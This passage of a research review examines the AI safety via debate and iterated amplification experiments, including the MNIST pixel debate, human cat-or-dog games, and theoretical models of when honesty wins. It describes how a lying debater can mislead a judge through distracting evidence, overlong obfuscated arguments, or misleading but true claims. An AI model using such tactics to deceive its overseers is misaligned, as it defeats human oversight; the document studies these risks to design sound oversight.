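For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits. If the image showed a 5, the liar claimed 0 in one game, 1 in the next, and so on. The liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded, so the 88.9% is the share of images on which the honest player won all nine games. If the judge tossed a coin in each game, the honest player would win all nine on one image in 512, or about 0.2%.

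The blog post also makes the liar's wins look more common than they were. It says the liar wins 11.1% of the games, but under the paper's scoring this is the share of images on which at least one of the nine lies worked. The liar won only about 1.2% of the individual contests if exactly one lie worked on each of those images, and 11.1% only if all nine did.

This way of scoring also favours the liar because the search involves chance, so an honest player who should win will sometimes choose badly and lose. Each image has nine games, and the liar needs to win only one. If the honest player should win every game on an image but slipped in 1% of them, independently, it would lose about 9% of such images. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by playing each lie three times with different random seeds (the starting points for the random choices) and averaging either the wins or the judge's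 scores. They did not specify which.

Without the averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four. The averaging added 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points respectively, a small part of the total improvement. The table also lists 83.8%, but that is the honest player's win rate when moving first in the four-pixel game with averaging.

The experiment took a lot of computation for such a small game. Nine lies, three seeds and two orders of play make 54 games per image. If the researchers played every combination on all 10,000 test images, they played 540,000 games for each number of pixels. In the six-pixel version, those games would have needed about 32 billion rollouts.

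### Why precommitment hurts the liar

With precommitment, the liar could still pick the best of the nine wrong digits but had to stick to it. This raised the honest player's average from 74.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 59.7% to 85.2% with four.

Suppose the image shows a 4. Without precommitment, the liar can start with pixels that would suit a 9, an 8 or several other digits. If the honest player responds with a pixel that rules out a 9, the liar can switch to pixels that suit an 8. The honest player needs the 4 to outscore all nine rivals on a single set of pixels, half of which the liar chose. With precommitment, the liar has to name a digit at the start. If it names a 9, the honest player can use all of its own pixels to distinguish a 4 from a 9. The claim that the image is an 8 is tested in a separate game, in which the honest player can choose different pixels.

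In the four-pixel game, each player reveals only two pixels. Two pixels may be enough to distinguish a 4 from a 9 but are rarely enough to rule out nine digits at once. This probably explains why precommitment made a larger difference there (25.5 percentage points) than in the six-pixel game (14.5).

Irving and colleagues regarded the version with precommitment as closer to the debates they had in mind, where an agent that abandons its answer loses, as in the holiday example. They included the version without it "for illustration". The rule against abandoning an answer is meant to keep debates short. Without it, an agent could change its answer whenever it was in trouble, and its opponent would have to refute every answer it might move to. The digit game measures how much committing to one answer helps the opponent when there are nine wrong answers, but an open question such as where to go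 on holiday has many more.

### Why it helps to move second

Both players did better when they moved second. Irving and colleagues explained this with a strategy-stealing argument, a form of reasoning from the mathematics of games. Suppose that Bob has a plan that always wins when he moves first. He can then win when he moves second as well, by staying one step behind:

1. Alice reveals her first pixel. Bob ignores it and makes the opening move of his plan.
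2. Alice reveals her second pixel. Bob ignores that one and gives his plan's reply to her first.
3. Alice reveals her third pixel. Bob gives his plan's reply to her first two.

The judge now has the same six pixels as if Bob had moved first and Alice had revealed her third pixel at the end. The order doesn't affect the scores, and the plan wins whatever Alice's last pixel is, so Bob wins. If Alice has already revealed a pixel that the plan calls for, Bob can reveal any other pixel and treat the new one as Alice's. Alice could do the same if she had the winning plan.

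The argument shows that, with perfect play, moving second is never worse than moving first, but the size of any advantage has to be measured. With precommitment, the honest player gained 2.9 percentage points from moving second with four pixels and 3.0 with six. Without precommitment, the gains were 17.4 and 14.1 points.

The paper does not explain why the advantage was so much larger without precommitment, but the likely reason is that a liar who moves last can choose a wrong digit after seeing all the other pixels. The liar needs only one more pixel that makes the judge rate any of the nine wrong digits highest, and the honest player cannot respond. With precommitment, the last pixel has to support the one digit that the liar named at the start.

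### Which lies succeeded

The six-pixel judge's mistakes on random pixels had no clear pattern, but most of the lies that succeeded in debate were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues thought this was probably a side effect of letting players reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has ink in most of the places where other digits have it. If the image shows a 3, nearly every pixel of the stroke would also fit an 8. The gap on the left side of the 3, where an 8 would close its loops, distinguishes the two. An honest player would want to show the judge a black pixel in that gap, but the rules don't allow it. Similarly, a 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly where the 4 has no ink.

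This also explains why some lies are easier in one direction than the other. To show that an 8 is not a 9, an honest player can reveal ink at the lower left, where a 9 usually has none. Showing that a 9 is not an 8 would require revealing that the same place is empty. The sample games that Irving and colleagues printed fit this explanation. The honest player won both games in which the liar called an 8 a 9, and the liar won the one game in which it called a 9 an 8. There are only 24 sample games, and the researchers chose them so that the liar would win half, so they illustrate the pattern but can't show how often it holds.

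In other samples, the liar twice passed off a 2 as a 3 and once passed off a 7 as a 2. The liar also claimed in two games that a 1 was a 2, winning one and losing the other. The outcome evidently depended a lot on the handwriting as well as on the pair of digits.

The original experiment did not let the players reveal black pixels. Allowing this would remove the honest player's handicap and might raise its win rate, but it would also give the liar new moves. The judge would need retraining, because it was trained only on nonzero pixels.

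### What the figures compare

Each row of the results compares two ways of choosing pixels for the same fixed judge. Either all the pixels are chosen at random, or an honest player and a liar each choose half. The judge gets the same number of pixels either way. The researchers did not test a single player choosing all the pixels, a gap that *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) set out to fill.

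The debate results without precommitment are the most comparable to the results with random pixels, because in both cases the judge sees one set of pixels and must rank the true digit above all nine others. Only the method of choosing the pixels differs. Debate gave the judge higher accuracy than random pixels did, by 15.0 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

Precommitment also changes the scoring. The true digit still has to beat all nine others, but the judge compares it with each one on a separate set of pixels, which the honest player can tailor to that comparison. The headline improvements of 29.5 and 37.0 points therefore combine the effect of better pixels with the effect of splitting one ten-way question into nine two-way comparisons. Irving and colleagues did not report how the judge would have done in those comparisons with random pixels. The split is a legitimate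 part of the method, since debaters are supposed to name their answers in advance. With four pixels, though, more than two-thirds of the headline improvement appeared only once the liar had to name a digit.

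## The cat-or-dog debate between people

The debate paper also describes a guessing game for three people, two debaters and a judge. Unlike the players in the digit game, these debaters talk, and anything they say may be false. Irving and colleagues wanted to try out the parts of debate that involve ordinary language and a human judge.

### The rules

The organiser picks a photograph of a cat or a dog at random and shows it to two players but not to the judge. One player argues that it shows a cat and the other that it shows a dog, so one of them has to lie. A random draw decides who lies, because both players might prefer to tell the truth if they could choose.

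The players can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on the photograph to show which part they mean. The judge sees these rectangles on a blank background and can ask the players questions. Each player may reveal one pixel per game, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is true. At the end, the judge decides who was telling the truth.

OpenAI released a prototype website so other people could play. The website handled the rectangles and pixels, while the players talked in the same room or over a separate text channel. Irving and colleagues also suggested a text version, in which the players argue about a Wikipedia page hidden from the judge and can reveal only one word of it.

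The judge can learn almost nothing about a photograph from two pixels alone, so the judge has to rely mostly on what the players say. The pixels matter mainly because either player could use one to expose a lie.

### How a liar gets caught

In the paper's example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice is honest, and Bob has to claim that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. If Bob denied that the spot was green, Alice could reveal the pixel and win. He therefore accepts the colour but says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass.

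Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle she has drawn. Bob now has to say whether those places are green. If he says they are, Alice can prove him wrong by revealing one pixel, and if he says they are not, he has to explain why the blade is so short. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob cannot think of a plausible answer. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

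Alice only has to describe what she sees, while Bob has to make up a picture that fits everything both of them have said. Each new explanation commits him to more details.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives another invented example, in which neither debater has to reveal a pixel. Red says the picture shows a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and says it is the pointed ear of a cat. Red replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be where the picture shows bricks. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red points out that there would then be a visible edge between the bricks and the animal, but the area is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

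### What an unspent pixel concedes

Irving and colleagues argued that letting each player reveal only one pixel does not severely limit the debate. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If this is false, Bob can see that and win by revealing the pixel. If he does not reveal it, he in effect admits that she is right. Alice can then describe more pixels, and the judge can accept each claim that Bob does not challenge. In principle, she could describe hundreds of pixels without either player revealing one. Irving and colleagues concluded that the only real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can understand it.

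The argument assumes that the judge can tell whether a claim is true by looking at the pixel, and treats one proven lie as decisive. It also assumes that Bob knows when Alice is lying. He always does in this game, because both players see the whole photograph, but two AI systems might not know the same things even if they started with the same information. In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, one commenter suggested that Alice could run a long computation before the debate and lie about the result. Bob would have no time to repeat the computation, so his failure to challenge her would not mean that he agreed.

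### What the informal games found

Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI. They reported that lying was "extremely difficult" as long as the players knew how to play, and that the honest player usually won. They did not publish how many games they played or how many the honest player won, and they left formal tests to future work. They thank three people in the acknowledgements for playing human-only versions of debate, but do not give the total number of players.

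Irving and colleagues say in their blog post that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, which makes the result harder to interpret. They did this to make the game fair to the liar, because constructing a detailed lie takes a lot of mental effort. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes how, without such a limit, the judge can ask each player to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. An honest player does this easily, while a liar may struggle to invent details that fast.

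This trick helps the judge find the liar, but it ruins the game as a test of debate, because the judge is detecting how hard it is for a person to lie quickly. An AI system might find lying no harder than telling the truth. Tone of voice and eye contact cause the same problem. Experimenters can remove some of these clues by showing judges a written transcript after the debate. In the informal games, the honest player's success probably depended partly on how quickly the judge could ask questions, and nobody reported the limit. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which called for proper experiments with people, acknowledges that the honest player's success may be an artifact that would not carry over to AI systems.

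The informal games show that people can play the game, and that some kinds of lie are hard to keep up when an opponent can see the same picture. They cannot show how often honesty wins, because nobody published a count. They also give little evidence of how an honest player would do against a skilled and highly motivated liar. In an experiment with inexperienced players, honesty might win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. To reduce this risk, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests letting debaters practise against each other and selecting those who win most often. Even these debaters might miss a better way of lying.

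Differences in skill could also hide an advantage for honesty. In the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter, apparently one of its authors, pointed out that the outcome of a debate between two people may depend more on who is smarter or a smoother talker than on who is honest. Having the same AI model play both sides should reduce this problem, though the commenter expected a model to still be better at arguing some positions than others. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, later had people debate strategically in front of less expert judges, as she told Filan (2021).

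### One player's account

Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, highlighted a more detailed account of the game by Vaniver, a forum user who had read a draft of the paper. Vaniver had played several times and won often. He thought knowing a lot about cats and dogs gave him a significant advantage. In one game, he was the honest player and the photograph showed a tortoiseshell cat. Dogs do not have this colouring, so he could describe where each colour was and argue that the animal had to be a cat. In another game, he was the judge, and both players agreed on a colouring that he knew only dogs have. The player arguing for a cat apparently did not know this, or they would have disputed the colours.

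This worried him, because a judge who knew less about animals would have had to take his word about tortoiseshell cats. A confident liar could make up a similar rule about which colours dogs come in. The honest player could not disprove that rule by revealing a pixel, as they could with a false claim about the pixel itself.

Cats and dogs have differently shaped faces, so a judge could learn a lot by asking both players to draw boxes around the eyes and nose. Vaniver thought the liar had almost no chance once the honest player had identified these, unless the liar could plausibly claim they were somewhere else. He thought a liar could do this with one cat by calling a spot on its chest the nose and describing the animal as a chocolate Labrador.

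Whiskers are fairly strong evidence of a cat, but a single pixel could not show whether the animal had any. A light pixel might be part of a whisker, white fur, or light reflecting off dark fur. Describing a whisker's shape would take many small rectangles.

The only feature Vaniver found reliably useful was the shape of the pupils. If a cat's pupils are narrow slits, the honest player draws a tall, thin box around one. The liar has to claim that the pupil is round, like a dog's, and draws a square box. A pixel just beside the slit is inside the square box but outside the thin one. The liar has to say this pixel is dark and the honest player that it is the colour of the iris, so revealing it shows who is right. This does not work if the cat's pupils are wide open and round.

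Vaniver's group also noticed that honest players had an advantage when everyone could talk quickly. An honest player could immediately point out the eyes, ears and paws, while the liar had to consider whether each lie would be easy to expose and whether each true statement would give the animal away. Liars could try to imagine a complete fake photograph before the debate began, but the planning time was not quite long enough. Vaniver wondered whether software should help the liar, for example by finding the most similar real photograph of the other animal. The liar could then describe that photograph instead of inventing one, which would make the game a better test of the arguments.

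Vaniver heard about, but did not see, a game in which the picture was a drawing that could have been either a cat or a dog. One player thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog, but both mistakenly believed they had been given the role of liar, so each argued for the animal they did not think it was. The drawing's huge, round pupils suggested a dog, and its pink, triangular nose suggested a cat. The players could agree on how pointed the ears were and still disagree about what that meant. No pixel could settle the question, and the judge had no obvious lie to find.

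### Disputed facts and disputed inferences

Vaniver's main objection was that revealing a pixel can settle a disagreement about a fact, but not necessarily one about what the fact means. Suppose the photograph shows a black cat. The honest player points to a dark pixel and says it is part of the nose. The liar agrees that the pixel is dark but says it is part of the animal's chest, where the fur is also dark. Revealing the pixel would only confirm that it is dark, which both players already accept.

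In the cat's-eye example, Alice found a way around this problem. She and Bob agreed that a pixel was green but disagreed about why. She then pointed out that Bob's explanation required green in other places too, so the colour of a pixel there could settle the disagreement. This works only if the two explanations imply different colours somewhere in the picture and the judge understands what each explanation implies. A judge who knows what grass looks like can follow Alice's argument, but might not know enough to follow a similar argument about medicine or engineering.

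In Vaniver's example, one debater argues that a drug lengthens life by clearing away old, damaged cells, and the other argues that it shortens life because too many cells die at once. They might agree on every measurement and still disagree about which effect matters more. The judge might need to know as much about the subject as the debaters do to decide who is right.

He accepted that some evidence might always prove the honest player right, such as the shape of the cat's pupils. But the liar could make five different arguments for a dog, and the honest player might be able to disprove only one of them, which would use up the pixel. Irving and colleagues intended one successful refutation to be enough, even if the opponent had made several other arguments. They acknowledged that human judges might find this rule unintuitive and still believe a convincing argument after a weaker one had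 failed.

The paper also considers disputed inferences, using an example from advanced mathematics. In simplified form, the debaters agree that an A is the partner of a B, that there is only one B, and that a B can have only one partner, but they disagree about whether there is only one A. A judge who doesn't know what A and B are can still work out that there is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about relying on this kind of judgement, and they noted that people often reason with concepts that nobody can define so precisely. For example, a judge cannot settle by logic alone whether a dark patch looks more like a nose or chest fur.

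### The replies

One commenter on Vaniver's account cited the paper's argument that not using the pixel is a concession. Vaniver replied that this works for obvious lies but not for a series of small ones. If a liar calls a light grey pixel medium grey, the judge may not be able to tell from that pixel alone which description is right. The honest player might also prefer to save the pixel in case the liar later calls a white pixel black.

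The commenter suggested that players give exact colour values instead of descriptions such as "medium grey". Computers usually store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Exact values largely solve the problem of vague colours, because an opponent can easily expose a false number by revealing the pixel. But players can still mislead the judge about what a pixel shows. In one of Vaniver's games, a player revealed a dark grey pixel, with a value of about 64 for each colour, and said it was part of the pupil. The opponent revealed a neighbouring pixel that was almost black, with values of about 8, and said that this was the real pupil. The first player had told the truth about the colour but misled the judge about which part of the eye it belonged to.

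The commenter also argued that the honest player could list the exact values of many pixels. Even if this did not prove that the other player was lying, it would make the honest player more likely to win. Because debate trains AI agents to win more often, a small advantage for honesty might be enough to teach both agents to tell the truth. Vaniver agreed that an honest player who could describe the whole image would be sure to win, since the judge could check one pixel that the honest player identified as false. But this assumes that listening to the players takes the judge very little time and effort. In the situations debate is meant for, the judge's time is scarce, and a non-expert may not be able to interpret a long list of measurements.

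For disputed inferences, the commenter suggested that the honest player could sometimes teach the judge what they needed to know, perhaps by pointing to a section of a textbook. In the tortoiseshell cat example, the judge could look up whether dogs have that colouring. The commenter was not sure what to do when no reference work covers the question.

If the debaters are uncertain, as they were about the drawing, they could say how confident they are in each point. Irving and colleagues proposed this for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated it. A commenter on the paper pointed out that even an honest debater with good judgement will be too confident about some points and not confident enough about others, so the opponent can look for the points where the debater was most overconfident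 and attack only those. Another commenter, apparently one of the authors, was relatively optimistic that better rules could fix this.

Despite his concerns, Vaniver was more optimistic about debate after playing the game than after reading the draft. He expected debate to play a small part in making AI safe. He still thought it was dangerous to train AI systems to persuade people, though somewhat less so when another system argues the opposite side.

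## How much the results could prove: the case for and the case against

The amplification experiments and the digit debate both succeeded. Whether this is evidence that the methods scale, meaning they would still work on tasks whose answers nobody can check, depends on how likely the same results would have been if the methods did not scale. Supporters can point out that either experiment might have failed, though sceptics can reply that OpenAI had removed most of the ways that could happen.

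### What could have gone wrong

Amplification could have failed to train at all, because X learned from answers that changed whenever X did. If X and H′ had drifted towards answers that were wrong but consistent with each other, no outside score would have corrected them. Self-training can fail badly, as the error avalanches in arithmetic showed. Christiano and colleagues presented their results as evidence that training can remain stable, with a reasonable amount of computation, even when its target keeps changing and nothing outside the system defines success. Training was stable on all five tasks, even though their questions were split in quite different ways, such as halving a power or choosing between two routes through a graph.

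In the digit debate, the honest player won all nine games on 88.9% of images. Honesty might have had no advantage, since the liar chose half the pixels, the six-pixel judge misread about two in five images on random pixels, and only one of nine lies had to work. Irving and colleagues thought that if the honest player beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, so an agent trained until it played perfectly would become honest. They did not need to train any agents to draw this conclusion.

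The experiments were also quick and cheap to run, because one program split the questions and another could mark the answers. Nobody had to recruit participants or wait ten years to see how a transit system turned out. If X had failed to learn permutations from flawless decompositions, there would have been little reason to pay people to decompose anything harder. No theory guarantees that self-play will work in every game, so Irving and colleagues wanted more games like the digit debate, which avoid the complications of language but share some property with human judging. Their blog post made the fairly modest claim that the mechanism can work, calling the tests "preliminary proof-of-concept experiments".

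### Objections to the amplification experiments

The sceptical argument rests on five premises. Each is a simplification that made the experiments easier or left out a difficulty of real use.

1. OpenAI supplied the splitting rules. A person in the role of H would have to find a way to split each question, but the programmers had already written one that worked. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or on whether a network could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. In defence of the design, a hand-written H separates two possible failures. If a person had split the questions and X had learned nothing, it would have been hard to tell whether the splitting or the training was at fault. For the human part, Christiano and colleagues relied on an analogy with organisations,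 which often do better than individuals. They expected copies of X to be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics. The analogy is reasonable, but the experiments add nothing to it.

2. The tasks split cleanly. Two correct subanswers and a correct look-up guarantee the right power of a permutation. Good estimates of what a transit system will cost and how many people will use it do not guarantee a good decision about whether to build it. Christiano and colleagues replied that subanswers only have to help a little, since a copy of X that has seen them should do better than one that has not. The shortest-path task offers some support for this. When H picks the better of two candidate first steps, it often improves on X's guess without finding the best step, and X still learned the task. But H made that choice by comparing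 distances, which are either right or wrong. None of the five tasks required H to weigh one kind of consideration against another.

3. H's primitive questions always got correct answers. In realistic use people would do the smallest pieces of work, and they make mistakes. Occasional random slips might do little harm, because X sees many examples and can learn the most common answer. Consistent mistakes are worse. If each element of a permutation had a 1% chance of a look-up that was wrong every time, a chain of 63 different look-ups would be entirely correct only about 53% of the time. A supporter can answer that amplification has always assumed that people can do the smallest pieces reliably, and that the experiments simply built the assumption in. That is true, but it means that the experiments could not reveal how much unreliability the method tolerates.

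4. OpenAI chose the mix of questions so that it covered the subquestions. The mix also determines how much of the network's limited capacity each kind of question gets. Christiano and colleagues left it to the designer of a realistic system to build a suitable mix around the questions people care about. One obvious approach would be to add each subquestion that H asks to the training set. The experiments did not need to try this, because the original mix already worked.

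5. X learned by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the amplified system to train a reward model, a network that scores X's behaviour, and then train X to get high scores. This would bring back the problem of proxies, because a capable X might find behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is mistaken. Imitating answers gives X much less opportunity to do so. The results contain no reply to this objection, since none of the experiments used a reward model.

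If all five premises hold, X would probably have learned to solve these puzzles even if nobody could ever use amplification to plan a transit system. Most of the premises come from Christiano and colleagues themselves, whose list of simplifications appears to be the fullest criticism of the amplification experiments as evidence. They left removing the simplifications and finding out whether the method is useful on complex real-world tasks to future work.

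### Objections to the digit debate

The case against the digit debate has four premises.

1. The judge had learned from true labels. Nobody could train a judge of economic policy on 60,000 correctly labelled policies. The labels did not tell the judge which player was honest, however, and human judges also bring knowledge from elsewhere to a debate. The objection still has some force, because the judge had practised on the same kind of image, with the same number of visible pixels, as it faced in the debates. A person judging an unfamiliar question has had no such practice.

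2. The players could not fake pixels. Debaters who use language can make false claims, and the judge has to decide which to believe. If an opponent can expose a false claim and the judge can check it, making the claim is a losing move, so leaving such lies out of the game changes little. This reply works for the colour of a pixel. It works less well for disputes about what an agreed fact means, which Vaniver encountered in the cat-or-dog game.

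3. The researchers assigned the roles. In a real debate both agents choose what to argue for, and may both choose the truth. Assigning the roles made the test harder in one respect, because every image had an opponent trying to win with a lie. But the reasoning that favours honesty on 88.9% of images works against it on the rest. On about one image in nine, at least one lie won, and training agents to win would reward that lie.

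4. The debaters did not learn. Their tree search shows what happens when both sides play well, but trained systems would at best come close to perfect play. Irving and colleagues hoped that agents near the optimum would still try to be honest, and admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument". A Go player who is losing may start a large, risky fight, because a small chance of winning is better than none. They pointed out that a losing debater might turn to misleading claims for the same reason.

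The digit game also left out a safeguard that Irving and colleagues considered important. When a question is too hard to settle in a short debate, an agent should be able to say so and win by showing that its ignorance is justified. They considered honest ignorance acceptable but successful lies potentially disastrous. In the digit game, the judge had to pick a winner however little the pixels revealed, so we cannot tell from the win rates whether debate would fail safely.

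### Which questions suit a short debate

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model inspired by the digit game. Their results help to show how far the experiment might generalise, though they did not set out to criticise it.

In their model, the world is a long list of features, like the pixels of an image, and the correct answer depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N rounds. The judge knows how common each possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores that a debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better. Both debaters play perfectly.

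If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on N or fewer, the judge gets it right, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on even one more, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether four switches are all on, each debater can reveal three features, and the judge thinks each switch has a 99% chance of being off. All four are on. The honest debater reveals three of them, and the liar spends every turn on irrelevant facts. The judge still thinks the last switch has only a 1% chance of being on, so the liar wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

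"AI safety via debate" describes two other kinds of difficult question. The first leads to an unstable debate, where the outcome stays uncertain until the end. If the question is whether an even number of switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off, the judge learns nothing about the answer until someone reveals the last switch. If the judge instead expects switches to be off, each one that turns out to be on makes the judge confidently change sides. The second kind allows distracting evidence, where a liar reveals an unlikely problem and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that cancels it. If each problem takes several turns to explain away, the honest debater runs out of turns.

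The guarantee doesn't cover the digit game, because each player revealed only two or three pixels and identifying a digit usually takes more. The honest player did well anyway, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a stroke carry much the same information, so a few can stand in for the rest. The high win rate therefore depends partly on the structure of handwritten digits. A sceptic can accept the result and still doubt that questions about economic policy have a similar structure.

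Kovařík and Carey also found types of question on which short debates come close to the truth. One is where the pieces of evidence are independent, as when weighing the pros and cons of buying a car. If strength means how far a piece of evidence shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour), the strengths simply add up:

final belief = starting belief + the N strongest points for − the N strongest points against

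The order of play then makes no difference, and any error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to use. That error can still decide the outcome. Suppose the judge starts out undecided, one side has ten points of strength 1, and the other has three points of strength 2. The full evidence favours the first side by 10 to 6, but after three rounds the second side leads by 6 to 3. The first side does not take the lead until the seventh round.

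In the other type, some features matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey considered debaters who reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, in a world where each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. If the answers lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the features allow, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/16 after sixteen. This result favors debate, provided someone can tell in advance that a real question has this structure.

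Their most practical suggestion is to treat a large change in the result when a different player speaks last as a warning sign that the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By this standard, precommitment improved the digit game a great deal. Moving second gave the honest player an advantage of about 3 percentage points with precommitment, and 14 to 17 without it. But a small advantage for the last speaker does not prove that a debate is working, since in the four-switch example the liar wins whoever goes first.

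As a similar check for debates with people, Irving and colleagues had proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

### The part that needed people

Irving and colleagues wrote that whether people are good enough judges "is an empirical question". They suggested remedies in case people fall short, such as taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training them. They acknowledged that someone could trust debate on questions about cats and dogs but doubt it on complex moral ones. To test this, they proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and checking whether debates with more steps change the amount of bias.

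Some of the clearest criticism of relying on the early results came from Irving, the first author of the debate paper, who wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with Amanda Askell in 2019. They wrote that researchers had candidate methods for learning from human reasoning, but nobody knew how these methods "behave with real people in realistic situations". They argued that many of the uncertainties "can only be answered by experiment" and urged the AI safety community to invest in the human side of the problem.

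OpenAI did some of this work in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe looking for rules that would let people who did not know a subject get correct and helpful answers from experts in it. The digit game had no equivalent of an expert whose explanation the judge might not understand.

Other early comments dealt more with the idea of debate than with the experiments. In his newsletter, Shah reported Vaniver's worry that the success of debate "relies on the toy examples being toy". Shah himself commented that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped him understand how a debate picks one path through a tree of arguments, but he did not assess the digit results. A forum user called gworley was more pessimistic in *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*. He liked the general direction but said he had thought about debate before the paper came out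 and did not expect it to work, because of limitations in debate itself. A good score on handwritten digits would do little to answer this objection.

More recent work gives a clearer idea of what the digit game left out. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how debate might form part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Irving was one of the authors, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The summary in the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* names three things that debate needs in addition to the game itself:

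- guarantees about exploration, meaning that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones
- a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are arguments so long and complicated that neither debater can find the flaw
- good human input

In the 2018 experiment, the players searched for moves instead of learning them, each game revealed at most six pixels, and no people took part.

### An illustration with invented numbers

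The following numbers are invented to show how the two sides can draw different conclusions from the same result. Suppose that before the experiments someone gives a method a 30% chance of scaling, and thinks a toy experiment would succeed 95% of the time if the method scales and 80% of the time if it does not.

Suppose that out of 1,000 methods, 300 would scale, and that 285 of those would pass the toy test, along with 560 of the other 700. Passing would then raise a method's chance of scaling from 30% to about 34% (285 of 845), while failing would lower it to about 10% (15 of 155).

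On these numbers, a toy experiment is much better at exposing a bad method than at confirming a good one. This fits the supporters' argument that such tests are worth running because they are cheap, but it also means that passing one is only weak evidence. Changing any of the three assumptions gives a different answer:

| Assumption | Chance of scaling beforehand | Chance of success if it scales | Chance of success if it does not | Chance of scaling after a success | Chance of scaling after a failure |
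|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| The test was almost bound to succeed | 30% | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| The test was a real risk | 30% | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Debate or amplification is a poor idea to begin with | 5% | 95% | 80% | 6% | 1% |
| A sound method could easily fail a toy test | 30% | 85% | 80% | 31% | 24% |

The main disagreement is about the 80% figure. Sceptics would raise it because the experiments had correct splitting rules, perfect look-ups and pixels that nobody could fake, all of which help a method pass whether or not it scales. Supporters would lower it because training on a moving target often goes wrong and the liar had many chances to win. Someone like gworley would object to the 30% figure instead.

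The 95% can also be disputed, since a sound method can fail a toy test for unrelated reasons. A network might be too small for the task, or a rule such as the ban on black pixels might handicap the honest player. In the amplification experiments, the comparison network trained on correct answers reduced this risk.

A test without people could also raise the estimate by only a limited amount. Suppose the 30% comes from a 60% chance that the machine learning works at scale and a separate 50% chance that people can do their part. Even if an experiment proved that the machine learning works at scale, the method would still have only a 50% chance of scaling. The 2018 experiments fell well short of such proof. If the main doubt is about people, the sceptics' figure seems closer to the truth, because X would have learned to compute σ¹³(1) just as well even if nobody could decompose a transit plan.

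Researchers can narrow the disagreement by testing three points. The first is whether a model trained by amplification can still learn when nobody supplies a way to break questions into subquestions. The second is whether the judge in the digit debate became more accurate because of the opposing debater or only because the pixels were better chosen. The third, which applies to debate experiments generally, is whether agents that see something hidden from the judge are a fair substitute for agents that reason better than the judge.

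## Whether amplification works when the decomposition is not supplied

In the 2018 experiments, H had a correct rule for splitting every question. Someone comparing two transit designs has no such rule, and would have to invent the subquestions and work out what the answers imply together. Sceptics doubt that people can do this well enough for X to learn from the results. Supporters reply that the splitting doesn't have to be very good.

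### How much a split has to help

Christiano and colleagues thought the subanswers only had to help a little, because a copy of X that had seen them would then give a better answer than X would alone, and X could learn from that answer. They added that with an outside measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose a split, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. Without such a measure, the split itself defines the task, so nothing outside the system would expose a split that makes the answers worse.

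Small gains can build up. The simplest way for copies of X to help each other is to vote. Suppose X is right 60% of the time on every yes-or-no question (an invented figure) and the copies make mistakes independently. A majority of three copies is then right about 65% of the time. If X learns to match the majority, the next vote is right about 72% of the time. Repeating this twice more raises the figure to about 80% and then 90%.

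The gains disappear if the copies share their mistakes, as copies of one model often will, because the vote then repeats the mistake. On a question that X gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time, and training X on the vote makes it less accurate.

Voting asks the same question several times, whereas amplification asks different subquestions and combines the answers. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, worked out when this produces better training answers. Let ε be the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong, and ξ the chance that the combined answer would be wrong even if every subanswer were right. The assembled answers are more accurate than the model's own direct answers whenever

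ε + ξ < the error rate of the direct answers

Correlation between mistakes lowers ε when every subanswer has to be right. If a question needs four subanswers and each is wrong 5% of the time, ε is about 18.5% when the mistakes are independent, but only 5% when all four go wrong on the same questions. Correlated mistakes do more damage than independent ones, however, when one copy is supposed to catch another's mistake, as in the vote.

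Better training answers do not guarantee a better model. Shin and colleagues' proof for the trained model requires 2(ε + ξ) to be below the model's current error rate, even with unlimited data and perfect training. A split that helps only a little does not meet that condition, so the model may still improve, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

For permutations, ξ was zero. When people do the splitting, ξ is the main unknown, and more accurate subanswers cannot reduce it.

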